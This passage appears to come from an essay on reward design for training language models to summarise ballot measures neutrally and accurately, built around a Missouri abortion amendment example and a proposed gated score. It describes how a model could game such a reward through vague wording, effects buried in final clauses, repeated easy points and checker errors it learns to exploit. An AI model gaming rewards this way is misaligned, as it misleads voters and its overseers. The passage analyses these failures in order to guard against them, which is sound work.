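Developers disagree about whether presenting both sides is a fault. In Du, Kamble and colleagues' *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), the software company Writer calls its model the most even-handed of those it compared, because it presented both sides in 80 percent of its answers to divisive questions. The judge in political consistency training would mark down many such answers as evasive. Presenting both sides makes sense when the question is whether a tax is a good idea, but there is usually one correct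 answer to whether a measure would raise the tax.

Missouri's proposal to repeal its abortion-rights amendment shows how the two aims can collide. Here are three possible summaries:

> **Bland:** The amendment would change the state constitution's rules on abortion.
>
> **Selective:** The amendment would allow abortion in medical emergencies, for fetal anomalies and, before twelve weeks, after rape or incest.
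>
> **Direct:** The amendment would repeal the right to abortion that voters approved in 2024 and ban most abortions. It would allow exceptions for medical emergencies, fetal anomalies and, before twelve weeks, rape and incest.

Suppose a judge considers the selective summary somewhat favorable to supporters because it mentions only what the amendment would allow, and the direct summary somewhat favorable to opponents because it opens with "repeal the right" and "ban". Suppose lawyers have also listed four essential effects: the repeal, the ban, the exceptions for emergencies and anomalies, and the exception for rape and incest. The balance points follow Phan and colleagues' scale, but the judgments are invented.

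| Summary | Balance points | False statements | Essential effects stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 4 | None | 0 of 4 |
| Selective | 2 | None | 2 of 4 |
| Direct | 2 | None | 4 of 4 |

A reward for balance alone would teach the model to write the bland version. An entailment check wouldn't prevent this, because the bland version contains nothing false. Phan and colleagues' rule about substance wouldn't either, because all three summaries are purely descriptive and would score zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from. Only the list of legal effects shows that the bland version doesn't mention that voters would lose a right.

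A reward for fidelity alone has the opposite weakness, because a model could repeat a flattering official title such as "Tenant Protection Act" without penalty.

### A proposal for combining the two aims

One solution is to score a summary's neutrality only after it passes a check of its legal effects. This is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it on bills. The reward could work like this:

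1. A summary that states anything false gets 0.
2. A summary that states nothing false but omits an essential effect gets half the share of essential effects it states, which is always less than 0.5.
3. A summary that states every essential effect correctly gets 1 point plus a neutrality score between 0 and 1.

If the four balance points convert to a neutrality score of 1, the bland summary scores 0, the selective one 0.25 and the direct one 1.5. A summary with the same content as the direct one, in words both sides accepted, could score up to 2. The partial credit in step 2 lets the model learn even when none of its drafts passes.

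The usual alternative is to add the scores together. *MaxIM* (2026), which trains a model to update a summary as new information arrives, combines a score for sufficiency with one for consistency and gives consistency less weight. A weighted average of legal effects and neutrality would rank the bland Missouri summary above the direct one whenever legal effects counted for less than a third of the total. In the proposed design, the bland summary could never rank above the direct one, however neutral it was.

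Above all, the design needs a list of each bill's essential effects that lawyers from both sides agree on in advance. Phan and colleagues needed only about 1,000 prompts. If two lawyers spent two hours each per bill, lists for 1,000 bills would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Developers would also need ratings from supporters and opponents to test the neutrality judge. They should exclude measures that courts have already examined, such as the Massachusetts tax cut, from the training data and use them for a final test.

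A model could still earn the reward without writing good summaries. It might get credit for mentioning the repeal by writing only that the amendment "would affect existing abortion rights." A stricter check would give another model only the summary and have it answer a question such as "Would the constitution still protect a right to abortion before viability?" If the summary didn't contain the answer, it wouldn't get credit for that effect. The model being trained might also put an unwelcome effect in the last clause, or repeat easy points as the legal reasoning model did with statutes. So the neutrality score would have to cover order and emphasis, and the check should count each effect only once.

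Mistakes by the checker are harder to prevent. During training, a model writes thousands of drafts, and any false wording that the checker accepts can earn a reward and become more common. A different checker for the final test, as Phan and colleagues used for their judge, would reveal some of these errors. Lawyers should also read a random sample of the summaries that passed, because both checkers may miss a link to another law.

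The checker's false alarms would also affect training. Demir and Canbaz's models rejected about 2.2 percent of true claims, so each extra sentence slightly raises the chance that an accurate summary scores 0. Over time, the model would learn to state the essential effects and omit almost everything else, including details that matter to only a few voters. Sending rejected drafts to a second checker before scoring them would reduce this pressure but make training more expensive.
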